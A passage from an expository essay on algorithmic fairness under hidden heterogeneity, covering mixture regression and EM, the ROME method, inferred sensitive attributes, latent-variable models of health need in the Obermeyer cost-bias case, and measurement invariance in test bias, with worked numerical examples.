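This weight does no harm in a large dataset if the model has the right number of groups and the right shape of noise, because the true lines then maximise the likelihood. It matters when the model cannot fit everyone. Suppose 60% of people have outcomes near 0, 35% near 10 and 5% near 20, and the analyst allows for two groups with a common variance. The best fit puts one group's mean near 0 and the other's near 11.25, the mean of the remaining 40%. The squared error from that second mean is about 1.6 for the people near 10 and 77 for those near 20. The model still fits the smallest group poorly, as a pooled regression would, but now within one component of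 the mixture.

### Predicting for a new person

The E-step uses a person's outcome, and for a new person the outcome is what we want to predict. Without it, the model has only the shares to go on. The best prediction under squared error is then

$$0.9\times x+0.1\times3x=1.2x,$$

which is exactly the pooled line from the earlier example. An analyst can recover both groups' lines perfectly and still predict no better for new people than least squares does.

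The mixture describes the uncertainty better, though. At $x=2$, it implies a 90% chance of an outcome near 2 and a 10% chance of one near 6, which is more useful than a prediction of 2.4 with a wide margin of error.

Better predictions require features that help identify a person's group. If a person with features $s$ belongs to the minority with probability $p(s)$, the prediction becomes $\big(1+2p(s)\big)x$. Someone with $p(s) = 0.8$ then gets a slope of 2.6 instead of 1.2. Machine learning researchers call this design a *mixture of experts*, where each group's regression is an expert and the part that calculates the probabilities is the gate.

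### ROME's robust weights

*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* presents ROME (Robust Mixture Ensemble), a method that models hidden groups and protects the worst-served one. One version fits a linear regression for each group by EM, with a gate that predicts group membership from sensitive attributes. But after fitting, it drops the gate and combines the groups' lines into a single line, using the same weights $u_k$ for everyone.

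The weights come from a theorem by Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They extend an idea from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, which is to maximise the *explained variance* in the worst group. For outcomes with a mean of zero, this is the amount by which the model's mean squared error is lower than that of predicting zero for everyone. If $x$ has variance 1, a common slope $b$ explains

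$$\mathbb E[y^2]-\mathbb E[(y-bx)^2]=2b\beta_k-b^2$$

of the variance in group $k$. With group slopes of 1 and 3 and a positive $b$, the group with slope 1 always has the lower value, $2b-b^2$, which is largest at $b=1$.

| Common slope | Majority's excess error | Minority's excess error | Majority's explained variance | Minority's explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest worst-case explained variance) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
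| 1.2 (least squares) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.96 | 5.76 |
| 2 (lowest worst-group squared error) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The two criteria give different slopes, and the one behind ROME's weights leaves the minority with a larger error than least squares does. That criterion favours the group with the weakest relationship between predictor and outcome, whatever the group's size. If the minority had the slope of 1 and the majority the slope of 3, the criterion would still give a slope of 1, and the minority would have no excess error.

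In general, the theorem's solution is the weighted average of the groups' predictions that is closest to zero. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes this as the effect common to all groups. If one group has a positive slope and another a negative one, the resulting slope is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann treat a zero as a warning that an ordinary regression may mislead, since its predictions could have the wrong sign for some groups.

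There are good reasons to prefer explained variance for some purposes. At a slope of 2, predictions for 90% of people are no better than if the model ignored $x$. The slope with the lowest worst-group error is also sensitive to unusual groups. If a few people had a slope of 11, that solution would rise from 2 to 6, while the slope with the largest worst-case explained variance would stay at 1. Wang and colleagues note that noise does not affect the explained-variance weights, whereas a noisy group can dominate when the aim is the lowest worst-group squared error. Minimax regret is also unaffected by noise, and in this example it gives a slope of 2. They show that it becomes computationally intractable under some limits on the weights, but without limits it is as easy to compute as the explained-variance solution. An analyst who cares about the worst group's error could therefore use minimax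 regret to combine the lines from EM instead.

ROME does keep its weights within a distance $c\sqrt G$ of equal weights, where $G$ is the number of groups and the analyst chooses $c$. In the example, the slope is $2-2c$ for $c$ up to 0.5. The worst-group error is lowest at the tightest limit, $c=0$, where the groups have equal weights and the slope is 2. A looser limit only lets the robust criterion move the slope away from 2, which raises that error.

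### How the EM version performed

In the paper's simulations, which had four hidden groups, 8,000 people and 20 features, the EM version recovered the groups' coefficients well, although half of the people started in the wrong group. The worst-group mean squared error fell by 11% on average over 100 simulations, from 36.56 with pooled regression to 32.59 with the best value of $c$.

However, the noise variance in these simulations was only 0.01, so a predictor that used the right line for each person would have had an error close to 0.01. Nearly all of the remaining 32.59 comes from using one line for four groups whose coefficients often have opposite signs. EM had found a line that fit each group, but the final averaging step discarded most of that information.

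On three real datasets, the EM version sometimes failed to converge or fitted nearly the same line to every group, which amounts to a pooled fit. The paper attributes this to weak group structure and poor starting values. The published E-step also fixes the noise variance at 1, which may have contributed. In the dataset on crime rates in American communities, squared errors are typically about 0.02. On that scale, a community that lies exactly on one line and 0.2 away from another has almost the same likelihood under both (a ratio of 1 to 0.98), so the E-step can hardly distinguish the groups unless the analyst rescales the outcome.

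### ROME's mixture of experts

The other version of ROME keeps the gate when it makes predictions. Both the gate and the experts are small neural networks, and the prediction for a person with sensitive attributes $s$ and other features $x$ is

$$\hat y=\sum_k w_k(s)\,h_k(x),$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th expert. The experts never receive the sensitive attributes. In one variant the gate uses only those attributes, and in another it uses all the features. Training minimises a sum in which the average loss has a weight of 95% and the loss of the worst inferred group has a weight of 5%.

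The worst-group term can miss a badly served group whose members are hard to identify, because low membership weights reduce its calculated loss. The formula multiplies each squared error by the person's membership weight, then divides the sum by the number of people with a weight above 0.1 rather than by the total weight. If every squared error is 10, the group's loss is 9 when all the weights are 0.9, but 3 when they are all 0.3.

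The next table shows the worst-group mean squared error (lower is better) on three datasets. The groups are based on recorded attributes, which are sex and age for law students, the shares of Hispanic residents and of young residents for communities, and race for the census data.

| Method | Law school grades | Community crime | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with sensitive attributes | 0.8184 | 0.0285 | 0.0046 |
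| Ordinary network without them | 0.8300 | 0.0326 | 0.0053 |
| Adversarial reweighting | 0.8287 | 0.0300 | 0.0053 |
| Bounded group loss | 0.8269 | 0.0298 | 0.0053 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, all features | 0.8233 | 0.0286 | 0.0048 |
| ROME, gate uses sensitive attributes only | 0.8144 | 0.0287 | 0.0047 |
| ROME, gate uses all features | 0.8127 | 0.0271 | 0.0049 |

The paper calls a method "fair" if the sensitive attributes do not enter the outcome prediction directly. ROME qualifies, as do the three baselines that don't use the attributes as inputs. ROME did better than all three on every dataset. On the law data, its error was 1.7% lower than that of bounded group loss, the best of the three baselines on that data.

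This comparison gives ROME an advantage, because its gate receives information that those baselines lack. On the law data, giving an ordinary network the sensitive attributes lowered its worst-group error from 0.8300 to 0.8184, about two-thirds of the way to ROME's 0.8127. On the crime data, adding the attributes took the network about three-quarters of the way, and on the census data the network with the attributes did slightly better than ROME. This network also had a higher worst-group $R^2$ than ROME on the law data (0.1225 compared with 0.1181) and the census data.

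The gains also depend somewhat on the groups used for evaluation. With communities grouped by their shares of Black and Hispanic residents, the variant whose gate used only sensitive attributes had a worst-group error of 0.0407, compared with 0.0379 for bounded group loss. The variant with all the features still did best, at 0.0369. The significance tests compare ten training runs with different random seeds. They show that the differences are unlikely to come from the randomness of training, but they don't measure how much the differences would vary if the test data covered other people.

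### Whether routing avoids using the attribute

Although the experts never see the sensitive attributes, those attributes can still affect the prediction through the gate. Suppose two applicants differ only in race, so that one expert predicts 10 for both and the other predicts 20. If the gate gives the first applicant weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second applicant weights of 0.2 and 0.8, their predictions are 11 and 18, a difference of 7 due entirely to race.

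In the example with two slopes, a model whose gate sends each group to its own expert predicts $x$ for the majority and $3x$ for the minority. An ordinary regression with the product of $x$ and the group attribute would make the same predictions. So a model that routes by a sensitive attribute still uses it, and a lender would face much the same legal difficulty as with a coefficient for race. The lender would also need to know the attribute of every new applicant. The design does restrict how the attribute can affect a prediction, since every prediction must be a weighted average of the experts' predictions from the other features.

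The EM version can avoid this if the analyst leaves sensitive attributes out of the groups' regressions. Those attributes are then used only in training, and two applicants with the same other features get the same prediction. But everyone's predictions come from the same line, which had large errors in the simulation.

### Inferring an attribute that nobody recorded

Both versions of ROME need the sensitive attributes for training. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, assume that nobody recorded the attribute at all. Their aim is also different: they want to limit the attribute's influence on predictions, not to lower the worst group's error. The method has three steps:

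1. Choose features that are likely to depend on the attribute, such as marital status for sex, and fit a mixture model to them by EM. This gives each person a probability of belonging to each group.
2. Regress every feature on these probabilities and keep the residuals, which have no linear relationship with the inferred groups.
3. Predict the outcome from the probabilities and the residuals together, while limiting how much of the variation in the predictions the probabilities can explain. For yes-or-no outcomes, a penalty on the covariance between predictions and probabilities replaces the limit.

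With a limit of zero, the predictions depend only on the residuals. Lin and Booth calculate how much this reduces accuracy if the inferred groups are correct. Suppose two equally large groups have means of $x$ that are 2 apart, $x$ has variance 1 within each group, and the outcome is $x$ plus noise with variance 1. Across both groups together, $x$ has variance 2 and the outcome has variance 3, so an ordinary regression explains two-thirds of the outcome's variance, while the residuals of $x$ explain only one-third.

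The loss falls mainly on the smaller group. With shares of 90% and 10% instead, removing the group difference adds 0.04 to the majority's mean squared error and 3.24 to the minority's, although the ordinary regression was equally accurate for both groups. The same conflict arises with demographic parity.

Can the features reveal the hidden attribute in the first place? For categorical features, Lin and Booth give a counting rule. With $K$ groups and features that have $M_d$ categories each, the data must provide at least as many free proportions as the model has unknowns:

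$$\prod_d M_d-1\;\ge\;(K-1)+K\sum_d(M_d-1).$$

A single yes-or-no feature gives one proportion, but a two-group model has three unknowns. If 30% of people have some trait, the groups could be equal in size with rates of 20% and 40%, or they could make up 90% and 10% of people with rates of 25% and 75%. No amount of data on that trait would distinguish these cases. Three yes-or-no features give seven proportions for seven unknowns. Having at least as many proportions as unknowns is necessary but not sufficient, since the features cannot distinguish the groups if their rates are the same in both.

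For a normally distributed feature, the groups' means must be far enough apart. With two groups, classifying at least 95% of each group correctly is guaranteed if the distance between the means, in standard deviations, is at least

$$1.645+\sqrt{1.645^2+2\ln(a_1/a_2)} .$$

This distance is 3.3 for equal groups and 4.3 for shares of 90% and 10%. With the unequal shares and a distance of 2, the model would still classify 93% of people correctly, but it would assign 54% of the minority to the majority group. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has found the smaller group. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows the group means and shares.

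On real data, Lin and Booth recovered the attribute only roughly. The AUC was 0.70 for sex in the census income data, 0.62 for race in the COMPAS data on reoffending, and 0.57 for sex in a dataset of 452 heart patients.

Even so, disparities between groups fell. They measured the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, which would be zero under equalised odds. On the census data it fell from 0.046 to 0.025, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.7%. On COMPAS it fell from 0.242 to 0.130, and accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.8%. These gaps were no larger than those of a comparison method that used the recorded attribute. (Their other measure of disparity is harder to compare, because for their own method they substitute a distance that they define on the inferred groups.)

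In the census data, Lin and Booth inferred sex from age, marital status and relationship status. The mixture may have separated married from unmarried people more than men from women. Since marriage is related to both sex and income, making predictions depend less on it could narrow the gap between the sexes even when the guess of sex is rough. Lin and Booth warn that fairness towards inferred groups may not carry over to the real ones.

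One of their rules for choosing the features adds to this risk. For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst may pick the features whose inferred groups differ least in outcomes. Groups drawn at random would show almost no difference, so this rule can favour an inferred attribute unrelated to the real one.

### Overlap and ambiguous data

Mixture regression estimates are less reliable when the groups overlap. Langevin (2026), in *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures*, shows that maximum likelihood can give substantially biased estimates of every parameter in a limited sample, and that the bias grows with the overlap. This is a particular problem for small groups, because much of the evidence about their regression lines comes from people who could as easily belong to the majority.

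Some ambiguities remain even without overlap. Suppose $x$ is always 0 or 1, and at each value half of the outcomes are 0 and half are 10. The data could come from one group whose outcomes are always 0 and another whose outcomes are always 10, or from one group whose outcomes rise from 0 to 10 as $x$ increases and another whose outcomes fall from 10 to 0. Both descriptions have the same likelihood, and more data at the same two values of $x$ would not distinguish them. Data at a third value would, because at $x=2$ the first description predicts outcomes of 0 and 10, and the second predicts 20 and −10.

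### Local optima

EM raises the likelihood until its updates stop changing the estimates, but these estimates may not give the highest likelihood. In the basic mixture, EM can stop in this way at the pooled fit. If both groups start with the same slope, every person's probabilities of belonging to each group equal the groups' shares. Both weighted regressions then give the pooled slope of 1.2 in every round.

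Kwon, Qian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* that EM reaches the right answer from random starting values when there are two groups, but noted that it may fail with three or more. Luo and Hashemi (2025) extended the theory to groups of unequal and unknown size in *Structural Properties, Cycloid Trajectories and Non-Asymptotic Guarantees of EM Algorithm*. They proved that EM converges from any starting values when there is no noise. Progress is slow while the estimated coefficients are nearly at right angles to the true ones, and very fast once the estimates are close to the true coefficients.

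These guarantees need strong assumptions. Luo and Hashemi's model has two groups with exactly opposite coefficients and normally distributed features. Slopes of 1 and 3 fit this pattern only if the analyst first subtracts $2x$ from every outcome, which requires knowing the midpoint of the slopes in advance. *EM Converges for a Mixture of Many Linear Regressions* (2019) notes that finding the best fit is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

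Analysts therefore run EM from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This can fail if each group has its own noise variance, because when a group's line passes exactly through one person's outcome, the likelihood can rise without limit as that group's variance shrinks to zero. The highest likelihood then belongs to a "group" of one person. Making all groups share the same variance, or setting a minimum variance, prevents this.

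### How many groups

The analyst also has to choose the number of groups. The paper on ROME suggests information criteria, which reward a higher likelihood and penalise extra parameters. One of these, BIC, favours adding a group with its own slope and share if the log-likelihood rises by more than $\ln n$. This works when the groups' noise has the assumed shape. If the noise is slightly skewed, adding a group that doesn't exist can still improve the fit a little. Suppose it adds 0.001 per person to the log-likelihood. With 1,000 people, the gain is 1, below the threshold of 6.9, but with 100,000 people the gain is 100 and the threshold is only 11.5, so BIC favours adding the group.

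Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved a general result of this kind for Bayesian mixtures, which assign a probability to each possible number of groups. If the assumed shape of the groups is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number falls to zero as the data grow, and larger and larger numbers become more probable. If a maximum is set, the estimate usually ends up at that maximum. They also found that the estimated number rose with sample size in two sets of gene expression data. Their theorem covers mixtures of distributions without predictors, but adding groups also compensates for the wrong noise shape in a regression.

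An analyst who chooses the number of components by prediction error on held-out people doesn't have to assume that there is a true number of groups. ROME's mixture of experts used this method to select two, three or four experts. On the census data, one variant had two experts and the other had four, and their worst-group errors were 0.0047 and 0.0049. But if the error is averaged over everyone, the analyst can easily overlook an extra component that helps only a small group.

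### Groups that match no social group

The groups that a mixture regression finds need not be different kinds of people. Suppose $x$ has mean zero and the outcome is $|x|$ plus a little noise for everyone. A mixture of two lines fits this with slopes of −1 and 1, and its "groups" are the people below and above the mean of $x$, even though a single nonlinear formula would describe everyone.

With only one outcome per person, a mixture can treat chance variation as a group, just as robust optimisation can. Repeated outcomes for the same people would show whether a group is real, because its members would keep having unusual outcomes.

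The paper on ROME does not assume that its inferred groups correspond to demographic ones. They could not have matched one to one on the law data, where the model used two experts and the evaluation compared eight combinations of sex and age. Protecting the worse of the two inferred groups does not guarantee protection for any of those eight, so the analyst still has to measure their errors separately, which requires a record of sex and age for at least some people.

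## Modelling the outcome as a hidden quantity

Mixture regression treats people's groups as hidden but, like the reweighting methods, assumes that the recorded outcome measures what we care about. Suppose a health insurer wants to know how much care its patients need and uses their costs as the outcome. If patients in one group see doctors less often and cost $2,000 less than equally sick patients in another, a model could predict every cost perfectly and still rank the first group's need too low. An audit would find zero error in both groups, and minimax fitting would have nothing to correct.

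One remedy is to treat need as a latent variable, infer it from several imperfect records, and predict it instead. This can work, but the analyst has to know something about the records that can't be learned from the data.

### The health-cost case

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes with extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm predicts a patient's costs for the coming year from past insurance claims and does not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualify automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it prompts their doctor to consider the programme.

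The data included scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

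This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to getting care, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

To estimate the effect on selection, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

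| Outcome used in training | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive and sick patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training on an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

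Comparing candidate outcomes may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients from the same case was enough to find the least biased of these three outcomes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) stresses that the choice of features matters too. For example, living far from a clinic may lower a patient's costs without lowering their need. Adding distance to a model of cost would then improve its predictions of cost but make it worse at finding patients who need care.

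The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. A condition enters the record only after a diagnosis, so people who rarely see a doctor will seem healthier than they are.

### Several indicators of one hidden outcome

A measurement model combines several imperfect records, or indicators, instead of picking one. Let $z$ be a patient's need and $y_j$ the $j$-th indicator:

$$y_j=\tau_j+\lambda_j z+e_j .$$

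The intercept $\tau_j$ is the indicator's average when $z$ is zero, the loading $\lambda_j$ is how much it rises with each unit of need, and $e_j$ is noise.

The central assumption is conditional independence, which means that the indicators are unrelated among people with the same need. Any correlation between them must then come from need, and this makes it possible to estimate the loadings without ever observing $z$. If $z$ and all the indicators have variance 1, the correlation between indicators $j$ and $k$ is $r_{jk}=\lambda_j\lambda_k$. With three indicators, it follows that

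$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} .$$

If the correlations are $r_{12}=0.48$, $r_{13}=0.40$ and $r_{23}=0.30$, then $\lambda_1^2=0.64$ and the loadings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The best estimate of a person's need weights each indicator in proportion to $\lambda_j/(1-\lambda_j^2)$, so the first indicator gets more than twice the weight of either of the others.

Conditional independence can easily fail. Suppose the first two indicators are total costs and avoidable costs. A night in hospital adds to both, so they will be correlated even among people with the same need. If this raises $r_{12}$ from 0.48 to 0.63, the formula gives a loading of 0.92 for total costs, and the third indicator's loading falls from 0.50 to 0.44. The estimated "need" is then partly a measure of spending. This can't be detected from three indicators, because three loadings can fit their three correlations exactly.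 With four indicators, there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the problem can show up as a poor fit.

### Predicting hidden health

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, applied a measurement model to the health-cost case. They used the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which is a synthetic imitation of the confidential records. Their eight indicators of health were the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure, blood sugar, anaemia, kidney function, cholesterol, total costs and avoidable costs. (Total and avoidable costs overlap, as in the example above.) A further equation predicts hidden health from the previous year's records $x$ and race $s$:

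$$z=\gamma^\top x+\beta s+\text{noise}.$$

The method has four steps:

1. Split the patients at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Fit the measurement model and the prediction equation together on the training half by maximum likelihood, with race among the predictors.
3. Set race to "Black" for every patient in the test half.
4. Predict each patient's hidden health from their own records and this common value of race.

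The analyst includes race when fitting the model because features correlated with race would otherwise absorb part of its effect. With race included, $\gamma$ describes how the records relate to health among patients of the same race. Setting race to one value for everyone then adds the same constant to each score. Two patients with the same records get the same score, and the ranking would be identical if the common value were "White".

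Boeschoten and colleagues compared three scores by how many fewer chronic conditions White patients had than Black patients with the same score.

| Score | Fewer conditions among White patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| Predicted cost, with race set to one value | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Predicted hidden health, with race set to one value | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

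When the outcome was cost, setting race to one value removed less than half of the gap. Changing the outcome to hidden health as well removed nearly all of it. However, the comparison favours the hidden-health score, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the indicators used to fit that score but not the other two. A model trained on that number alone might have done as well. A harder test would use a measure of health that was not used in the fitting.

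Setting race to one value can also create a gap. Suppose Black patients need 0.5 units more care than White patients with the same records. Giving both groups the same score would hide that extra need. The small remaining gap suggests that this did little harm here, but it could matter where the records miss more of one group's illness.

### An ambiguity that more data cannot resolve

Suppose recorded costs average 10 in group A and 8 in group B. People in group B may be healthier, or they may need just as much care but have recorded costs that are 2 lower at every level of need. Both explanations predict the same costs, so even millions of records could not distinguish them.

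Adding indicators does not solve this by itself. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in average need, B minus A, and let $\delta_j$ be the amount by which indicator $j$ is higher in group B than in group A among people with equal need. The observed difference in the indicator's average is

$$d_j=\lambda_j\Delta+\delta_j .$$

With $J$ indicators, the analyst has $J$ observed differences and $J+1$ unknowns. Each new indicator adds one of each, so the analyst has to assume that at least one indicator works the same way in both groups, which makes its $\delta_j$ zero. For example, suppose three indicators have loadings of 1 and observed differences of −2 for cost, 0 for diagnoses and +1 for blood sugar.

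| Indicator assumed to work alike | Implied difference in need | Shift in cost | Shift in diagnoses | Shift in blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −2 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Diagnoses | 0 | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| Blood sugar | +1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

All three rows fit the data perfectly, and they imply that group B needs less care, the same amount or more.

Researchers who study psychological tests call an indicator *invariant* if people with the same level of the hidden quantity have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé (2018), in *Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests*, distinguish several levels of invariance, including a weaker one where groups share the same loadings and a stronger one where they also share the same intercepts. A cost record that is always 2 too low for group B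 is invariant at the weaker level, because cost still rises by the same amount with each unit of need, but not at the stronger level, because the intercept differs between groups. *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis* warns that many researchers wrongly believe equal loadings are enough.

Boeschoten and colleagues looked for such shifts by letting the intercept of one indicator at a time differ by race. They estimated that White patients' costs were 21.9% higher than Black patients' at the same level of hidden health, and they found a statistically significant shift in all eight indicators. But each estimate assumes that the other seven indicators work the same way in both groups. These assumptions contradict each other, so the figure of 21.9% is less certain than its narrow interval of 18.7% to 25.2% suggests.

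Agreement between indicators doesn't prove that they measure need equally well in both groups. Costs, diagnoses and hospital visits all depend on whether a patient can get to a doctor, so all three could under-record one group's need. Evidence for trusting an indicator has to come from outside the model. For example, an insurer could give the same blood tests to a random sample of patients from both groups.

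### One measurement scale or two

An analyst who suspects that the indicators work differently between groups might fit a separate measurement model to each. *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) compares this approach with a single model shared by both groups, and applies measurement models to the predictors as well as the outcome.

In their version, separate models give each group its own scale with the same average. This erases any real difference between the groups, which a shared scale would keep. If that difference helps predict the outcome, removing it reduces accuracy mainly for the smaller group, as it did in Lin and Booth's method.

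Kraus and Kern's simulations show the same pattern. They generated datasets of 1,000 people in which hidden healthcare costs helped determine health, and varied how strongly race was related to those costs. With separate scales for the cost predictor, error grew as that relationship strengthened, and it grew most for the disadvantaged group when that group was a small minority. Error stayed low for both groups with a shared scale.

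This result depends on the simulated indicators having the same intercepts and loadings in both groups, which made a shared scale correct by design. If the groups had truly been equal and the records had been 2 too low for one of them, the shared scale would have turned that recording error into a false difference in health, and separate scales would have removed the error. A compromise is to share the intercepts and loadings only for indicators the analyst has reason to trust, and let the others differ between groups.

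On the synthetic health data, the choice of scale for the cost predictor made almost no difference. The mean squared error for Black patients was 1.005 with a shared scale and 1.008 with separate ones, and the error for White patients was about 0.575 with either. At the same predicted risk, Black and White patients had similar cholesterol, kidney function and numbers of chronic conditions, but their blood sugar, blood pressure and anaemia differed.

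### Assuming that the groups are truly equal

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to assume no real difference between the groups. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) does this for yes-or-no outcomes. It assumes that each person has a hidden fair label, independent of the sensitive attribute, and that the recorded label is a distorted version of it, with distortion that can differ by group. The model predicts the fair label, so its predictions satisfy demographic parity if the model describes the population accurately.

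In their synthetic data, half of each group has a positive fair label, but the recorded labels favour the majority:

| Fair label | Recorded as positive in the majority | Recorded as positive in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 80% |
| Negative | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone | 65% | 45% |

An analyst would see only the recorded labels, with rates of 65% and 45%. Those rates could equally come from accurate records of two groups that really differ. Choi and colleagues' model would treat the whole gap as distortion, because it allows for no other explanation. In the health case, Black patients had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 1.2, so assuming equal need could hide a real difference in illness.

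The method also assumes that, for people in the same group with the same hidden fair label, the distortion does not depend on any other feature. This would fail if, for example, a biased manager worked at only one branch. Without this assumption, the model could fit just as well with a hidden label unrelated to anything in the data. Even with it, swapping the hidden label's two values leaves the fit unchanged but reverses every prediction. Choi and colleagues therefore start the EM algorithm with the hidden label equal to the recorded one.

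On the synthetic data, their method predicted the fair labels about 17 percentage points more accurately than a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. But they generated these data from a model that met both assumptions. On three real datasets, nobody knew the fair labels, so they could only check that the predictions stayed close to the recorded ones. The model also fitted the real data better than a comparable model that forced the recorded labels to be independent of group. The better fit doesn't support the assumption of equal groups, since the distortion can account for any gap in recorded rates.

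### Learning the recording process elsewhere

Bayesian Bias Elimination, the method in *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2024), allows the groups to differ. It instead requires outside knowledge of the probability of each recorded value, given the hidden value and the group. An analyst might get these probabilities from a smaller study that measured the hidden quantity directly.

Suppose such a study finds high costs in 90% of high-need patients in group A, 50% of high-need patients in group B, and no low-need patients in either group. In a new population, 45% of group A and 25% of group B have high costs.

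- In group A, the share with high need is 0.45/0.9 = 50%. In group B, it is 0.25/0.5 = 50%.
- Among patients in group A without high costs, 5 in every 55 have high need, or 9%.
- Among patients in group B without high costs, 25 in every 75 have high need, or 33%.

A low-cost patient in group B is therefore almost four times as likely to have high need as one in group A. When there are many possible values, simple division no longer works, so the method uses EM to estimate the hidden distribution in each group. It then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each hidden value is for each person, and bases the decision on the most likely value or on which side of the threshold has more probability.

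The outside knowledge has to hold in the new population. If the true figure for group B in that population were 60% instead of 50%, the share with high need would be 42%, and the method would overestimate it. The records must also help distinguish high-need patients from low-need ones. If both were equally likely to have high costs, the share of patients with high costs would not show how many had high need.

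Binkyte and colleagues tested the method on synthetic populations in which one group's average differed from that in the original study but the recording process stayed the same. The method identified hidden values more accurately than a decision tree trained on the study's data. On the final yes-or-no decisions, the tree did almost as well when the population resembled the study, but worse when the population differed. Learning how records arise has this advantage over learning to predict need directly from records because the best prediction also depends on how common high need is.

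They also used American health survey data on 8,243 people, treating chronological age as the recorded outcome and biological age as the hidden quantity. Their method almost eliminated the difference between Black and White people in how often it correctly identified those with a biological age of at least 75. But biological age is itself estimated from biomarkers, so the test compared one indirect measure of ageing with another.

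### Equal measurement and different prediction lines

Even when an indicator works the same way in both groups, one regression line generally does not fit both. Educational researchers met this problem in studying college entrance tests. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, defined a test as biased for a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for that group. She compared Black and White students at three colleges. Their regression lines did not differ significantly at two of the colleges. At the third, the predictions were too high for Black students, and she concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour.

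A perfectly fair test can produce the same pattern. As in the earlier exam example, let the score be $x=z+u$, where $z$ is now ability and $u$ is noise. Suppose that ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups, that its mean is 500 in group 1 and 400 in group 2, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 50. The share of the variance in scores that reflects ability is then $\rho=100^2/(100^2+50^2)=0.8$ within each group. For someone in group $g$ with score $x$, the best estimate of ability is

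$$\mathbb E[z\mid x,g]=0.8\,x+0.2\,\mu_g ,$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group's mean ability. A student with a score of 450 has an expected ability of 460 in group 1 and 440 in group 2. If college grades depend only on ability, the two groups need different prediction lines, although the test measures everyone in the same way. A single line would predict too high for group 2.

The two groups would have the same line only if the test were unfair. If it scored everyone in group 2 too low by 25 points, the estimate for that group would become $0.8(x+25)+0.2\times400=0.8x+100$, which is the line for group 1. This test would be unbiased by Cleary's definition. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (Millsap, 1998) proves two theorems on when prediction lines can have different intercepts although measurement is invariant.

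The same conflict affects selection. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) shows that an invariant test generally has different error rates in groups with different averages. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores above 500 on the fair test, and students are qualified if their ability is above 500.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants admitted | 85% | 78% |
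| Unqualified applicants rejected | 85% | 93% |
| Admitted applicants who are qualified | 85% | 67% |
| Rejected applicants who are unqualified | 85% | 96% |

Qualified students in group 2 are less likely to get in, because more of them are only just above the threshold, where a little bad luck is enough to fail. Yet those who do get in are less likely to be qualified, because group 2 has many more students just below the threshold who can pass by luck. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that this effect may partly explain why studies often find that tests predict too high for minority students. (Heesen and Romeijn (2022) later corrected and generalised some of their results in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*.)

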